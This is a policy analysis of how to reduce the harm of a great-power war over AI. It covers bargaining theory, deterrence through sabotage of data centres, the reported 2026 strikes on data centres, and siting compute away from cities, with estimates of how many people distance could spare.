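# Reducing the harm of a great-power war over AI: where compute is sited, treaties on new weapons, ways to end the war, and defensive technology

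## Why great powers might fight over AI, and what reducing the harm means

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and some international security analysts think the competition could lead to war. Both are great powers, meaning states able to fight a major war against any other, and both have nuclear weapons, as does Russia. How many people such a war killed, and how long it lasted, would depend partly on choices that governments and companies make beforehand about where to put data centres, which weapons to limit by agreement, whether to prepare ways to end the fighting, and what defences to build.

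Developers train and run AI systems on compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Training builds a model, usually over weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Inference is running the finished model to answer users, and the same data centre can do both. An attacker who wants to stop a rival's next model would aim to disrupt training, while the firms, hospitals and armed forces that use existing models depend on inference.

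*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives several reasons why states treat advanced AI as a matter of security. If AI systems can do the work of skilled staff, a country's economic output comes to depend on how many chips it has. AI might also produce a weapon that lets one state subdue others without disturbing nuclear deterrence, such as a cyberweapon that cripples a whole country's infrastructure. Or it might give a state a way to stop a rival from retaliating with nuclear weapons, such as a near-perfect missile defence, which would leave the rival at that state's mercy. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which would speed up all later weapons research. A state that lost control of such a system would endanger everyone else too, so rivals have cause for alarm whether the project succeeds or fails.

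Some American politicians already speak of a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. They also quote President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

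### War as a failed bargain

A valuable prize does not by itself explain a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon started from the fact that fighting destroys lives and wealth. Whatever settlement a war ends in, both sides would have done better to agree on it at the outset and avoid those losses. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stops them from agreeing.

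Fearon's model has two states, A and B, dividing something worth 1, such as territory. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and the war costs A an amount *c*<sub>A</sub> and B an amount *c*<sub>B</sub>. War is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B.

Suppose that A would win a war with probability 0.6, and that the war would do 0.15 of damage to A and 0.20 to B. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 to A and 0.4 − 0.20 = 0.20 to B. A would rather settle if it gets more than 0.45, and B would rather settle if A gets less than 0.80, since that leaves B more than 0.20. Both therefore prefer a settlement to war whenever A's share is between 0.45 and 0.80. This is the bargaining range, and its width, 0.35, is the sum of the damage to the two sides. Making war less destructive narrows the range, which is the starting point of the main objection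 to doing so.

The result assumes only that the states do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide the stake finely or make side payments. Fearon found two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree on a settlement within the range. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and an incentive to bluff. AI probably makes this worse. As Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capabilities as one counts planes or missiles, and a secret cyber intrusion may have weakened one side without its knowledge. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win.

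The second reason is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger. Suppose the same two states divide the stake afresh every year, and a war would settle the division for good and do lasting damage. A is about to acquire a technology that will make its victory certain. From next year A could get 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 by fighting, so B has no reason to believe a promise that A will settle for less. That leaves B at most 0.15 a year, whereas it can expect 0.20 a year by attacking now. A can offer B the whole stake this year, but if B's leaders care about the future almost as much as the present, one good year does not make up for getting so little in every later year. B therefore attacks, although both states would have been better off with a lasting split at, say, 0.6.

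Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) derives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what there is to divide minus what each side could secure by fighting. In the example, the surplus is 0.35 and the shift is 0.40, so bargaining breaks down. This assumes that A leaves B as much as it credibly can. In Fearon's model, the stronger state instead presses its advantage every year, so almost any lasting rise in A's strength is enough to make bargaining break down between patient states.

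A war that begins this way is a preventive war, in which the attacker fights now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. This can happen even when both sides agree exactly about who is gaining and the declining side does not expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once it is weaker. Fearon's main historical case is 1914, when German leaders dreaded the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not have bound itself to restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. This motive made Berlin much more willing to risk a war, though Fearon did not think it had produced the war alone.

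Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, applied this reasoning to a period of very fast technological progress in which AI automates scientific research. States keep many of their promises today because they will deal with each other again and can punish a breach. A state that got far enough ahead might escape punishment, and rivals that foresaw this might prefer to go to war while they still could. In Fearon's model, a rising state can avoid such a war, and gain by doing so, if it limits or gives away some of its new strength. Cotton-Barratt's proposal for early agreements to share the power that AI brings, as well as its profits, follows the same logic, but it would be difficult to carry out in time.

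### Sabotage as deterrence

A state that feared a rival's AI project would have choices short of war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to disable the project, and they call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. espionage, to learn what the rival is building;
2. covert sabotage, to slow the work without an open breach;
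3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them;
4. physical attacks on the same targets;
5. wider hostilities, including attacks on many data centres and threats to things unconnected with AI.

They think the fourth step is probably unnecessary, though strikes did hit data centres in 2026.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because neither would survive the retaliation. Large data centres are hard to protect, so a state that seeks AI dominance must expect its rivals to disable its project, which may deter it from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers are already in this position, but that keeping it stable takes work. They recommend that each side understand the other's escalation ladder, so that neither mistakes a limited act for the start of a general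 war. They suggest that inspections could distinguish threatening projects from ordinary AI services. They also recommend city avoidance, which means siting data centres in remote areas.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimated the odds of three steps in the argument, taking the United States as the leader. He put the chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at about 70%. If it does, he gave about 60% to China acting forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if China does that, about 60% to the United States backing down. Together, these give a chance of roughly 25% that all three happen. They also imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China acts and the United States does not back down, the outcome in which a wider war looks most likely. These are one analyst's rough judgements,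 but they show that a person can find MAIM fairly plausible and still expect it to fail more often than it works.

Delaney's reasons for doubt are perhaps more useful than his numbers. An AI project becomes threatening gradually, unlike a nuclear launch, which is a distinct event. A leading state could also expand its computing capacity slowly enough that no single step provoked a response. He answers that deterrence can survive some vagueness, and that early, minor sabotage would show where a state's limits were.

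### How likely is a war over AI?

States that feared a decisive shift in power have sometimes fought to prevent it. People disagree about whether states would do so over AI, and the doubters have serious arguments.

Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of such a system. This disbelief is a weak protection against war, because it fades as AI improves. Delaney expects China's awareness to grow greatly in the coming years.

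Leaders who do believe in it may still not dare to strike a nuclear-armed rival. In a 2025 paper, Fearon argues that AGI will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. The paper appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection that RAND, an American research organisation, published with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House that September. A disarming first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The defender could add decoys, isolate its control systems from outside networks, or deliver weapons by means other than missiles. Fearon's example is North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with that of the United States but whose nuclear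 forces make it quite secure against invasion. If AGI cannot enable a rival to conquer them, states have much less reason to fight to stop that rival from building it.

War might also achieve less than its planners hoped. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even a perfect strategist cannot beat a competent, unpredictable enemy without substantial losses. In Ukraine, each advance in drones has led to jamming and netting. An army directed by AGI would still lose equipment and be limited by how fast it could replace it. Victory in battle would not guarantee political control either, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

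Finally, a state that is behind may have a better option than attacking. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might let the United States get to AGI first, collect what it can by espionage, and count on using the technology more effectively.

Most of these arguments concern what AI could actually do, but a preventive war depends on what leaders think it could do, and on this point the doubters concede more. Mueller stresses that beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the rate of progress towards it. Weisiger makes an exception for leaders who accept inflated claims about its military effects. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Even Fearon allows that nuclear powers can fight over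 vital interests. He compares such a conflict to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more nuclear risk.

A deliberate all-out attack to stop a rival's AI looks unlikely, because the losses it would bring are so obvious. Mueller makes the same point about great-power war in general, but adds that limited or deniable attacks are harder to deter and that small wars can grow into large ones. If a war over AI comes, it seems more likely to begin with a smaller act that escalates.

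### Other routes to war

AI might also play a part in a war that began over something else. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more dangerous. Data centres would be at risk even in a war that did not start over AI. Mueller notes, in the papers by Kreps and colleagues, that in a war over Taiwan either power might attack the other's AI sector to coerce it or to weaken its economy and armed forces.

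Smaller wars can draw in great powers as well. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) treat the risk as the product of four factors: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers become involved on opposing sides, how often their involvement escalates, and how often attempts to calm it fail. They think AI may raise the second and third, partly by shortening the time leaders have to decide, and may also make attempts to calm a conflict less effective. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the highest in data going back to 1946. No Cold War proxy war became a direct great-power war, but they attribute this to constant efforts to manage the danger, some of which barely succeeded. They do not estimate how likely a great-power war is, so their work gives reason to take this route seriously but does not show how it compares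 with the others.

### Preventing a war and reducing its harm

Preventing a war and making it less deadly are different aims, but both can reduce expected harm, which is the probability of war multiplied by the harm if war comes. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 2% chance of a war that would kill 50 million people. The expected harm is one million deaths. Halving either the chance of war or the number of people it would kill reduces this to 500,000. A measure that halved the deaths but doubled the chance of war would leave expected harm unchanged.

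The two aims can conflict in practice. Mueller lists placing likely targets near civilians as one way to make a threat of retaliation believable, because an attack on those targets would then seem more certain to escalate. This might help prevent a strike, but it would make a strike far worse if one happened.

It is worth working to reduce the harm of a war as well as its probability, because measures to prevent war often address only one cause. An agreement to share the gains from AI, for example, might remove a motive for preventive war but do little about a crisis over Taiwan. Building a data centre far from any city spares people who would otherwise live near a target, whatever the war is about.

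Four groups of measures could reduce the harm:

- **Siting and protecting compute.** Governments and companies can keep data centres away from populated areas, and can bury, disperse, duplicate or defend them.
- **Agreements on new weapons.** States can limit the most dangerous uses of autonomous, nuclear, biological and space weapons before a war begins.
- **Ways to stop.** Adversaries can prepare points at which the fighting could end, and keep their leaders able to talk and decide while it continues.
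- **Defensive technology.** States can build military defences that do not tempt either side to strike first, and can protect civilians against disease, cyberattack, power cuts and hunger.

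## The attacks on data centres in 2026

Data centres were occasional targets in war before 2026. Russia aimed some of its first cruise missiles at Ukrainian government data centres in 2022, according to *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), a post by the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British charity. Iran carried out the first deliberate strikes on privately owned data centres in March 2026, when it hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf. In the autumn Russia and Ukraine began to strike each other's data centres. Most of these sites sold cloud services, which are storage and computing rented over the internet, and a few also trained AI models.

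### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February. Within about three days, Iranian explosive drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged another in Bahrain, all belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, according to The Intercept, an American news site. The strikes interrupted the services of banks and payment platforms, Vogt and Kollars write in an article for the Modern War Institute at the US military academy. A month later another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

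Iranian state television justified the March strikes by saying that the centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. The Intercept could not establish whether these sites did any such work or whether the damage hindered any armed force. The lawfulness of the strikes depends largely on whether the sites did such work.

The damage lasted much longer than the outages. AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres with their own power supply, so that a customer with copies in two zones can survive the loss of one. On 15 September, six months after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones or only in Bahrain. It was still trying to recover data in the other two UAE zones, as Meduza, an independent Russian outlet, reported in *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. Copies in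 a second zone did not help in Bahrain because the damage spanned several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

Most customers had nevertheless resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, according to AWS, which Connor Martin quotes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The permanent losses therefore fell on customers who had kept everything in one place.

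### Russia's strikes on Ukraine

Russian forces began attacking Ukrainian data centres in mid-September. On 25 September they hit a Kyiv office building that housed a data centre of the telecoms company Datagroup, which said all its services kept running from backup sites. The next day they hit a Cosmonova data centre in another Kyiv office building. The data centre had to shut down, and several television channels went off the air, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). TechSpot reported in *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) that the attacks disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households.

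Ukraine had an advantage because it already kept critical data on servers in allied European countries. By late September, more firms were moving their data abroad, according to *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Morales, 2026).

Russia's defence ministry gave much the same reason as Iran, saying that the centres handled intelligence for the enemy's armed forces. A day later it posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox".

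### Ukraine's strikes on Russia

Ukraine called its own strikes in October a response to these. The Associated Press article *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services and derail AI research* (2026) gives dates for five of the Ukrainian strikes. The first three hit Yandex, which provides Russians with search, email, payments, taxis, deliveries and cloud services.

| Date | Place | Owner | Reported effect on the site |
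|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo | Yandex | Fire; the site shut down. It housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | Several modules out of action |
| 11 October | Vladimir region | Yandex | The site shut down |
| 14 October | Balakovo | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank | Extent of damage undisclosed |
| 18 October | St Petersburg | Serves VKontakte, a social network | Extent of damage undisclosed |

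All five were drone attacks. The Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point said its FP-1 drones had hit the Kaluga site, which has a design capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). A data centre is easy to disable because it is a large building full of delicate servers that cannot run without its power and cooling equipment. A drone with a fairly light explosive charge can do lasting damage.

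The loss of the Yandex sites disrupted many services in Russia and abroad. People could not pay, call taxis, collect orders or open their email. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that news sites, Pulkovo airport in St Petersburg and the continuous glucose monitors that some diabetics use also had problems. Some users of Yandex Pay could not reach their money, and one complained of having none left for food. Customers in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or meals. Russian commercial courts reportedly cancelled or postponed hearings.

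The three strikes caused so much disruption because Yandex had prepared to lose only one of its six data centres. It regularly practised shutting one down and moving the work to the others. In four days it lost two entirely and part of another, and after the third strike its cloud platform went into emergency mode.

Most of the disruption passed fairly quickly. Yandex said it restored most key cloud services in the following days by using its other sites. The Moscow Times reported in *From Banking to Taxis, Ukraine’s Data Center Strikes Disrupt Everyday Life* (2026) that by 19 October the outages had mostly meant temporary inconvenience for many Russians. But three days later the Associated Press described lasting disruption to banking, online shopping and ride-hailing, and most of the experts it cited expected repairs to take months, if not years.

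The damage to Russian AI is harder to establish. The three Yandex sites held all the company's working supercomputers, but by mid-October neither Yandex nor Sberbank had said whether any supercomputer was damaged, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Satellite images showed serious damage to the Yandex buildings. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, thought fire and soot had probably ruined much of the equipment and doubted Yandex could replace it within a year, if at all. The supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, a 2020 model that Western sanctions make hard for Russia to buy.

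Even a severe loss would matter little outside Russia, and Martin expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global race. Sberbank estimates that Russian AI is up to nine months behind the American and Chinese leaders, while a Kremlin-aligned university estimates as much as three to five years. Russia's AI developers were already struggling to get chips and electricity, as The Moscow Times noted in *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

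Sberbank reported no disruption from the strike on Balakovo. The site was still under construction, and its supercomputer, which Russian state media had described as the country's largest, was not due to start until 2027, so few people can have depended on it. This explains the lack of disruption more simply than better protection, which some Russian commentators credited. At least two of the Yandex sites, by contrast, hosted both cloud services and AI development, so an attack on either activity also affected the other. If this explanation is right, a strike on a site used only for training would disrupt civilian life much less than a strike on a mixed one.

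### How many attacks there were

NBC News counted 27 attacks on data centres by 17 October 2026. CEOBS cites this figure without explaining how the attacks were counted, but calls it conservative and says more attacks followed. About ten attacks up to that date are well known: three on AWS, one on Oracle, two in Kyiv, three on Yandex and one on Sberbank. Either many others drew little attention or NBC counted repeated strikes on the same site separately.

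Any count of these attacks also depends on what qualifies as one. On 28 September a Russian drone hit an office building in Dnipro, and the authorities did not say which companies were inside. On 18 October arsonists tried to set fire to a data centre in Vilnius, Lithuania, and some reports blamed Russia. CEOBS thinks the arsonists were more likely after equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service. Prominent reports of new strikes seem to have stopped after October, but this is only weak evidence that the strikes themselves stopped.

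### Who was harmed

The attacks harmed some people at or near the sites, and many more far away who lost a service. All the known deaths were at or near the sites, and all were in Ukraine. The 25 September attack on Kyiv's Solomianskyi district killed at least three people and injured seven, including a child, according to TechSpot, though it is unclear how many of them were in the building with the data centre. On 28 September a strike set fire to a building of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences, killing one person and injuring three. That building was not a data centre, but a telecoms company had an office nearby. There were also casualties in Dnipro. The Associated Press's survey of the strikes on Russia mentions no casualties, and neither do The Intercept's and the Modern War Institute's accounts of the attacks in the Gulf.

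The attacks affected far more people at a distance than near the sites. The Ukrainian outages alone reached 100,000 households, and probably millions of Russians lost a Yandex service. Most of them were inconvenienced for some days, and there are no reports of anyone dying because a service was down. Such deaths would be hard to trace, however. A diabetic whose glucose monitor stops working can come to serious harm, and people might not connect it with a fire in Sasovo.

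The deaths occurred in Kyiv, where the data centres were in ordinary office buildings, and not at Kaluga, where the target was in an industrial park. Location may explain the difference, but so may the heavy bombardment of Kyiv all that week or the different weapons that Russia and Ukraine use.

Rural sites can also be dangerous. The Balakovo data centre is close to the nuclear power plant that supplies its electricity, and a hydroelectric station is also in the area. Neither power station was reported damaged, but a drone that missed the data centre and hit one of them could have done much more harm than a strike on the data centre.

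Pollution is a further danger to people nearby, and the least understood. Large data centres contain batteries, backup generators that usually run on diesel, and plastics in cables and servers, all of which can give off toxic smoke when they burn. CEOBS points out that data centres are often in populated areas, and published a photograph of smoke from a Yandex fire rising behind blocks of flats. Little is known about what residents may have breathed in, partly because coverage of the attacks has focused on lost services.

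There is little public evidence of a military gain to weigh against these harms. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some cybersecurity experts said Russian bot traffic fell to 49% of its usual level after the Yandex strikes, and President Zelensky welcomed the drop, but the claim was soon disputed.

### How far this applies to a great-power war

None of these attacks was by one great power on another's frontier AI project. Russia is a great power, but Ukraine is not, and Russia's AI is well behind the frontier. Iran hit an American company's property in other countries, and the damage was to cloud services.

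The attackers were also at war already. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a state escalating from espionage and sabotage towards physical attacks on data centres, which they place near the most severe end of the range. In 2026, the attackers instead added data centres to a list of wartime targets that already included refineries and power stations. The strikes are good evidence that states at war will attack compute and that their enemies will answer in kind within weeks. They provide very little evidence about whether a state at peace would start a war to stop a rival's AI.

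A great-power war would also involve larger data centres and heavier attacks. Vogt and Kollars, in their Modern War Institute article, expect a single training run to need up to a gigawatt of power soon, about sixteen times the design capacity of the Kaluga site. A great power could use heavy missiles as well as drones, and could hit many sites at once along with the power stations that feed them. Such attacks would probably kill more people at the sites. The effect on services is harder to predict, because American and Chinese companies have far more spare capacity than Yandex to move work to, but their customers might need it all at the same time.

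### Changes to building plans

Iran has kept up its threats. On 11 March a semi-official news agency listed dozens of facilities in the region as suitable targets, including Microsoft and Google data centres. After the attack on Oracle's site, Iran declared eighteen technology companies legitimate military targets. In October its security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connecting them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

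Iran has also explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus of ten square miles that would draw five gigawatts. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was revising the plan. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant and eventually to take a fifth of the capacity. *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by MSN, reported that OpenAI had not signed a lease by mid-September and described the deal as apparently stalled. Insurance for such assets in the Gulf has become more expensive, but investors have not abandoned the region, and Saudi Arabia and Oman are still committing to data centres of several gigawatts.

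Russian companies have reacted by seeking backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*, an article from the Ukrainian state-run outlet UNITED24 Media. Klimarev expects many companies to rent computing in Europe, and thinks the authorities could become less eager to tighten control of the internet. A foreign site is safer only if the enemy is reluctant to attack the host country, and in March Iran was willing to strike American companies' data centres in both the UAE and Bahrain.

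## Placing compute away from cities

A country worried about attacks on its data centres can move them abroad or keep them at home but far from cities. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the second option, city avoidance. They take the idea from the Cold War, when the superpowers put missile silos and command facilities far from large populations, and they argue that placing data centres in remote areas would keep cities out of the crossfire if the data centres were attacked. Their one-paragraph proposal doesn't specify how far from a city is far enough, or how large a data centre has to be before the rule applies.

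The United States put its missile silos in thinly populated country. By the 1970s it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles across seven states, and the remaining silo fields are in Colorado, Wyoming, Nebraska, Montana and North Dakota, as Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University recounts in Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack* (2023). But many bomber bases and submarine facilities were near cities, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study for the US Congress. An attack on Mather Air Force Base would have put more than 600,000 people around Sacramento at risk from the immediate effects. Data centres can be built in more places than submarine bases, which need a harbour, but in fewer than silos, which can go almost anywhere with firm ground and a road.

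### What decides a site

Electricity matters most in deciding where to build a data centre. NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* found that nearby generating capacity was the best single predictor of where 4,283 American data centres stood. Closed coal plants near cities attract developers because the heavy power lines and grid connections are still there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that a new connection can take years in some parts of the country.

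Data centres also cluster where there are IT workers and fast internet connections. Water scarcity seems to deter developers less, although some large sites use up to 5 million gallons (19 million litres) a day, according to the Modern War Institute.

But cheap land and energy favor sites away from cities. Meta's Hyperion campus in rural Louisiana covers more than three times the area of New York's Central Park, according to *Meta Hyperion* (2026), part of a database that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images and permits. A site that large would be very hard to assemble inside a city. The campus will also need far fewer people to run it than to build it. The state's development agency expects 7,500 construction jobs and 1,000 permanent ones, according to Opportunity Louisiana's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*.

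The remaining constraint is delay to users, which mainly affects inference. During a training run, the chips exchange huge amounts of data with one another but very little with the outside world. Developers can send the training data ahead and copy the finished model to wherever it is needed. Inference benefits from being close to users because they are waiting for a response. Brookings therefore treats training as far less tied to location than inference.

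However, the delay can be short. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a data centre 1,000 km away adds at least 10 milliseconds to each exchange. This might matter for a live voice conversation, but it matters very little for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write its answer, and even less for an AI agent that works alone for an hour. Much inference could therefore move to remote land as well, if the network connections were good enough and customers accepted it.

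### Where the data centres are now

Most American data centres are in or near cities, but most of those planned or under construction are in rural areas. Seets and Radde (2026), in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, counted more than 3,000 in operation in February 2026, 87% of them in urban areas. Developers were planning or building more than 1,500 others, 67% of them in rural areas. About 38% of Americans live within five miles (8 km) of an operating data centre. Completing all the new ones would raise this to only 42%, partly because data centres tend to cluster.

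The New York University researchers seem to contradict this. They found 97.5% of data centres inside metropolitan or micropolitan areas and concluded that the rural data centre is largely a myth. But those areas consist of whole counties and include a good deal of farmland, whereas Seets and Radde used a finer classification. The two studies also answer different questions, since the New York team looked mainly at where data centres have already been built. A site can count as rural and still be a short drive from a city, and whether that is far enough to protect the city from an attack on the site depends on the weapon.

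Northern Virginia, in the suburbs of Washington, is the clearest case of compute built where many people live. NYU Tandon counts 610 data centres in the Washington metropolitan area, 14% of the national total. Washington would be a target in almost any great-power war. Virginia also has 287 planned data centres, more than any other state, so the concentration will probably grow. Nationally, 1,878 public schools are within a mile of an existing or approved data centre, according to an analysis by Brown University researchers in LA School Report's *Nearly 1,900 U.S. Public Schools Within a Mile of a Data Center*.

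Most of these buildings are too small to matter much to a rival that wants to stop a frontier AI project. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) covers 99 AI data centres, which together can supply 15.7 gigawatts to their computing hardware. The five largest have about 28% of this capacity. They are Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,246 megawatts), New Carlisle in Indiana (1,037), Stargate Abilene in Texas (824), Prometheus near Columbus, Ohio (676) and Fairwater near Atlanta (636). These figures are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

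The largest of them, Colossus 2, is in Memphis, a city of more than 600,000 people. It belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and stands in the Whitehaven area on a site that includes a converted warehouse, according to Data Center Map's *xAI Colossus 2*. A large gas-fired power station is close by. Speed seems to have mattered a lot to the company. It put its own gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests it may have done so to get approval sooner.

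Abilene is a middling case. The Stargate campus, which OpenAI uses, is on the outskirts of this city of about 125,000 people. Land is plentiful there, and another developer is building a 2-gigawatt campus just across the county line, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Meta's Hyperion comes closest to what Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. It is at Holly Ridge, in a Louisiana parish of about 20,000 people, and is designed mainly for training. It has no working capacity yet, but Epoch AI expects it to have 2,064 megawatts by the end of 2029.

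Much of the computing capacity that a siting rule would cover has not been built yet. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Governments could therefore influence where most frontier training takes place even if they exempted older urban sites, as long as they acted within the next few years.

China has had a policy of moving computing inland since February 2022, when it launched its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme. According to *More Than Meets the AI* (2025), from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, the aim was to process data from the crowded east in western regions with plentiful renewable energy and a cooler climate. The reasons it gives do not include protection from attack.

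The results are mixed. *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second) in August 2026. That is roughly a fifth of the 1.88 million petaflops that CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, reported for the whole country in March, if the two figures measure the same thing. CGTN also reported that eight national hubs hold more than 80% of the total, but that share is a poor measure of remoteness because the hubs include the regions around Beijing and Shanghai.

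ChinaTalk's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* is sceptical of the programme. It cites a Chinese industry newspaper which found that many eastern firms are reluctant to move their work west because of the delay, and that some western hubs still consist mainly of general-purpose computing. The big AI developers may be more willing to move. DeepSeek and Z.AI are among the companies planning giant data centres in Inner Mongolia, according to China Money Network's *China’s Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026). Large projects in China also need national approval, so Beijing could impose a siting rule more easily than Washington could, since many of the decisions in the United States are made locally.

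A western site can still be near many people. Huawei's 170-megawatt Horinger campus is at Hohhot, a regional capital whose municipality has more than 3 million inhabitants. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will double in size by early 2028, but it now has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### How many people distance could spare

A rough estimate of the scale assumes that people are spread evenly, so the number inside a circle of radius *r* is the population density times π*r*². A fairly dense suburb might have 1,500 people per square kilometre, and open country 5. A radius of 5 km can represent a nuclear explosion, and 0.2 km a conventional strike.

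| Radius | Area | People in the suburb | People in open country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 78.5 km² | about 118,000 | about 390 |
| 0.2 km | 0.126 km² | about 190 | fewer than 1 |

This is only an illustration. Some people inside the circle would survive, and some outside it would die. The calculation leaves out, among other things, fallout, spreading fires, toxic smoke and weapons that miss. It also leaves out the people working in the data centre, who would be in danger wherever it was built and might be nearly all the casualties at a remote site.

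Real places fall between the two columns. Memphis averages about 800 people per square kilometre, which would put around 63,000 people inside the larger circle. Hyperion's parish averages about 14 per square kilometre, which would put around 1,100 inside it.

Moving a site from the suburb to open country divides the number of people at risk by 300 in both rows, because the suburb is 300 times as densely populated. This spares more than 117,000 people in the nuclear case and fewer than 200 in the conventional one, so placing compute away from cities helps most against nuclear weapons. The second row probably understates the benefit in a conventional war, since an attacker may fire dozens of missiles or drones at one site, and air defences can bring some of them down on whatever is underneath.

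A wide strip of empty land would protect nearby residents from an accurate conventional strike nearly as well as a remote location would. On a campus the size of Hyperion, there are probably no homes within 200 metres of a central building. A suburban data centre would need a much smaller plot to keep its neighbours 200 or 300 metres away. Where power or staffing needs make a remote site impractical, such a buffer seems a sensible second best.

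### Fallout from strikes on remote silos

Remote missile silos would not have kept civilians safe, which is a reason for caution about remote compute. *The Effects of Nuclear War* drew on US government studies from 1974 to 1978, which estimated that a Soviet attack on the silos alone would kill between 2 million and 20 million Americans within 30 days. Most would die from fallout and few from the blast. Fallout is radioactive dust that forms when a nuclear fireball touches the ground, vaporises soil and lifts it into the cloud. The wind can carry this dust hundreds of kilometres.

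The range is so wide because the number of deaths depends on things nobody can know beforehand. Seasonal changes in the wind alone could alter it by a factor of about three. It also depends heavily on how many people find good shelter and stay in it. Early official estimates made favourable assumptions about shelter. According to Drell and von Hippel (1976), US defense secretary James Schlesinger gave the Senate a figure of about 800,000 deaths from an attack on all 1,054 silos, assuming that people had extensive civil defence and used it.

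Philippe repeated the exercise with modern weather records, simulating an 800-kiloton explosion at each of 450 American silos for every day of 2021. Deaths ranged from 340,000 with the winds of 1 July to 4.6 million with those of 2 December, and averaged 1.4 million. These figures also assume that people have warning and can shelter for at least four days. Scientific American reports that the toll could be twice as high without adequate shelter.

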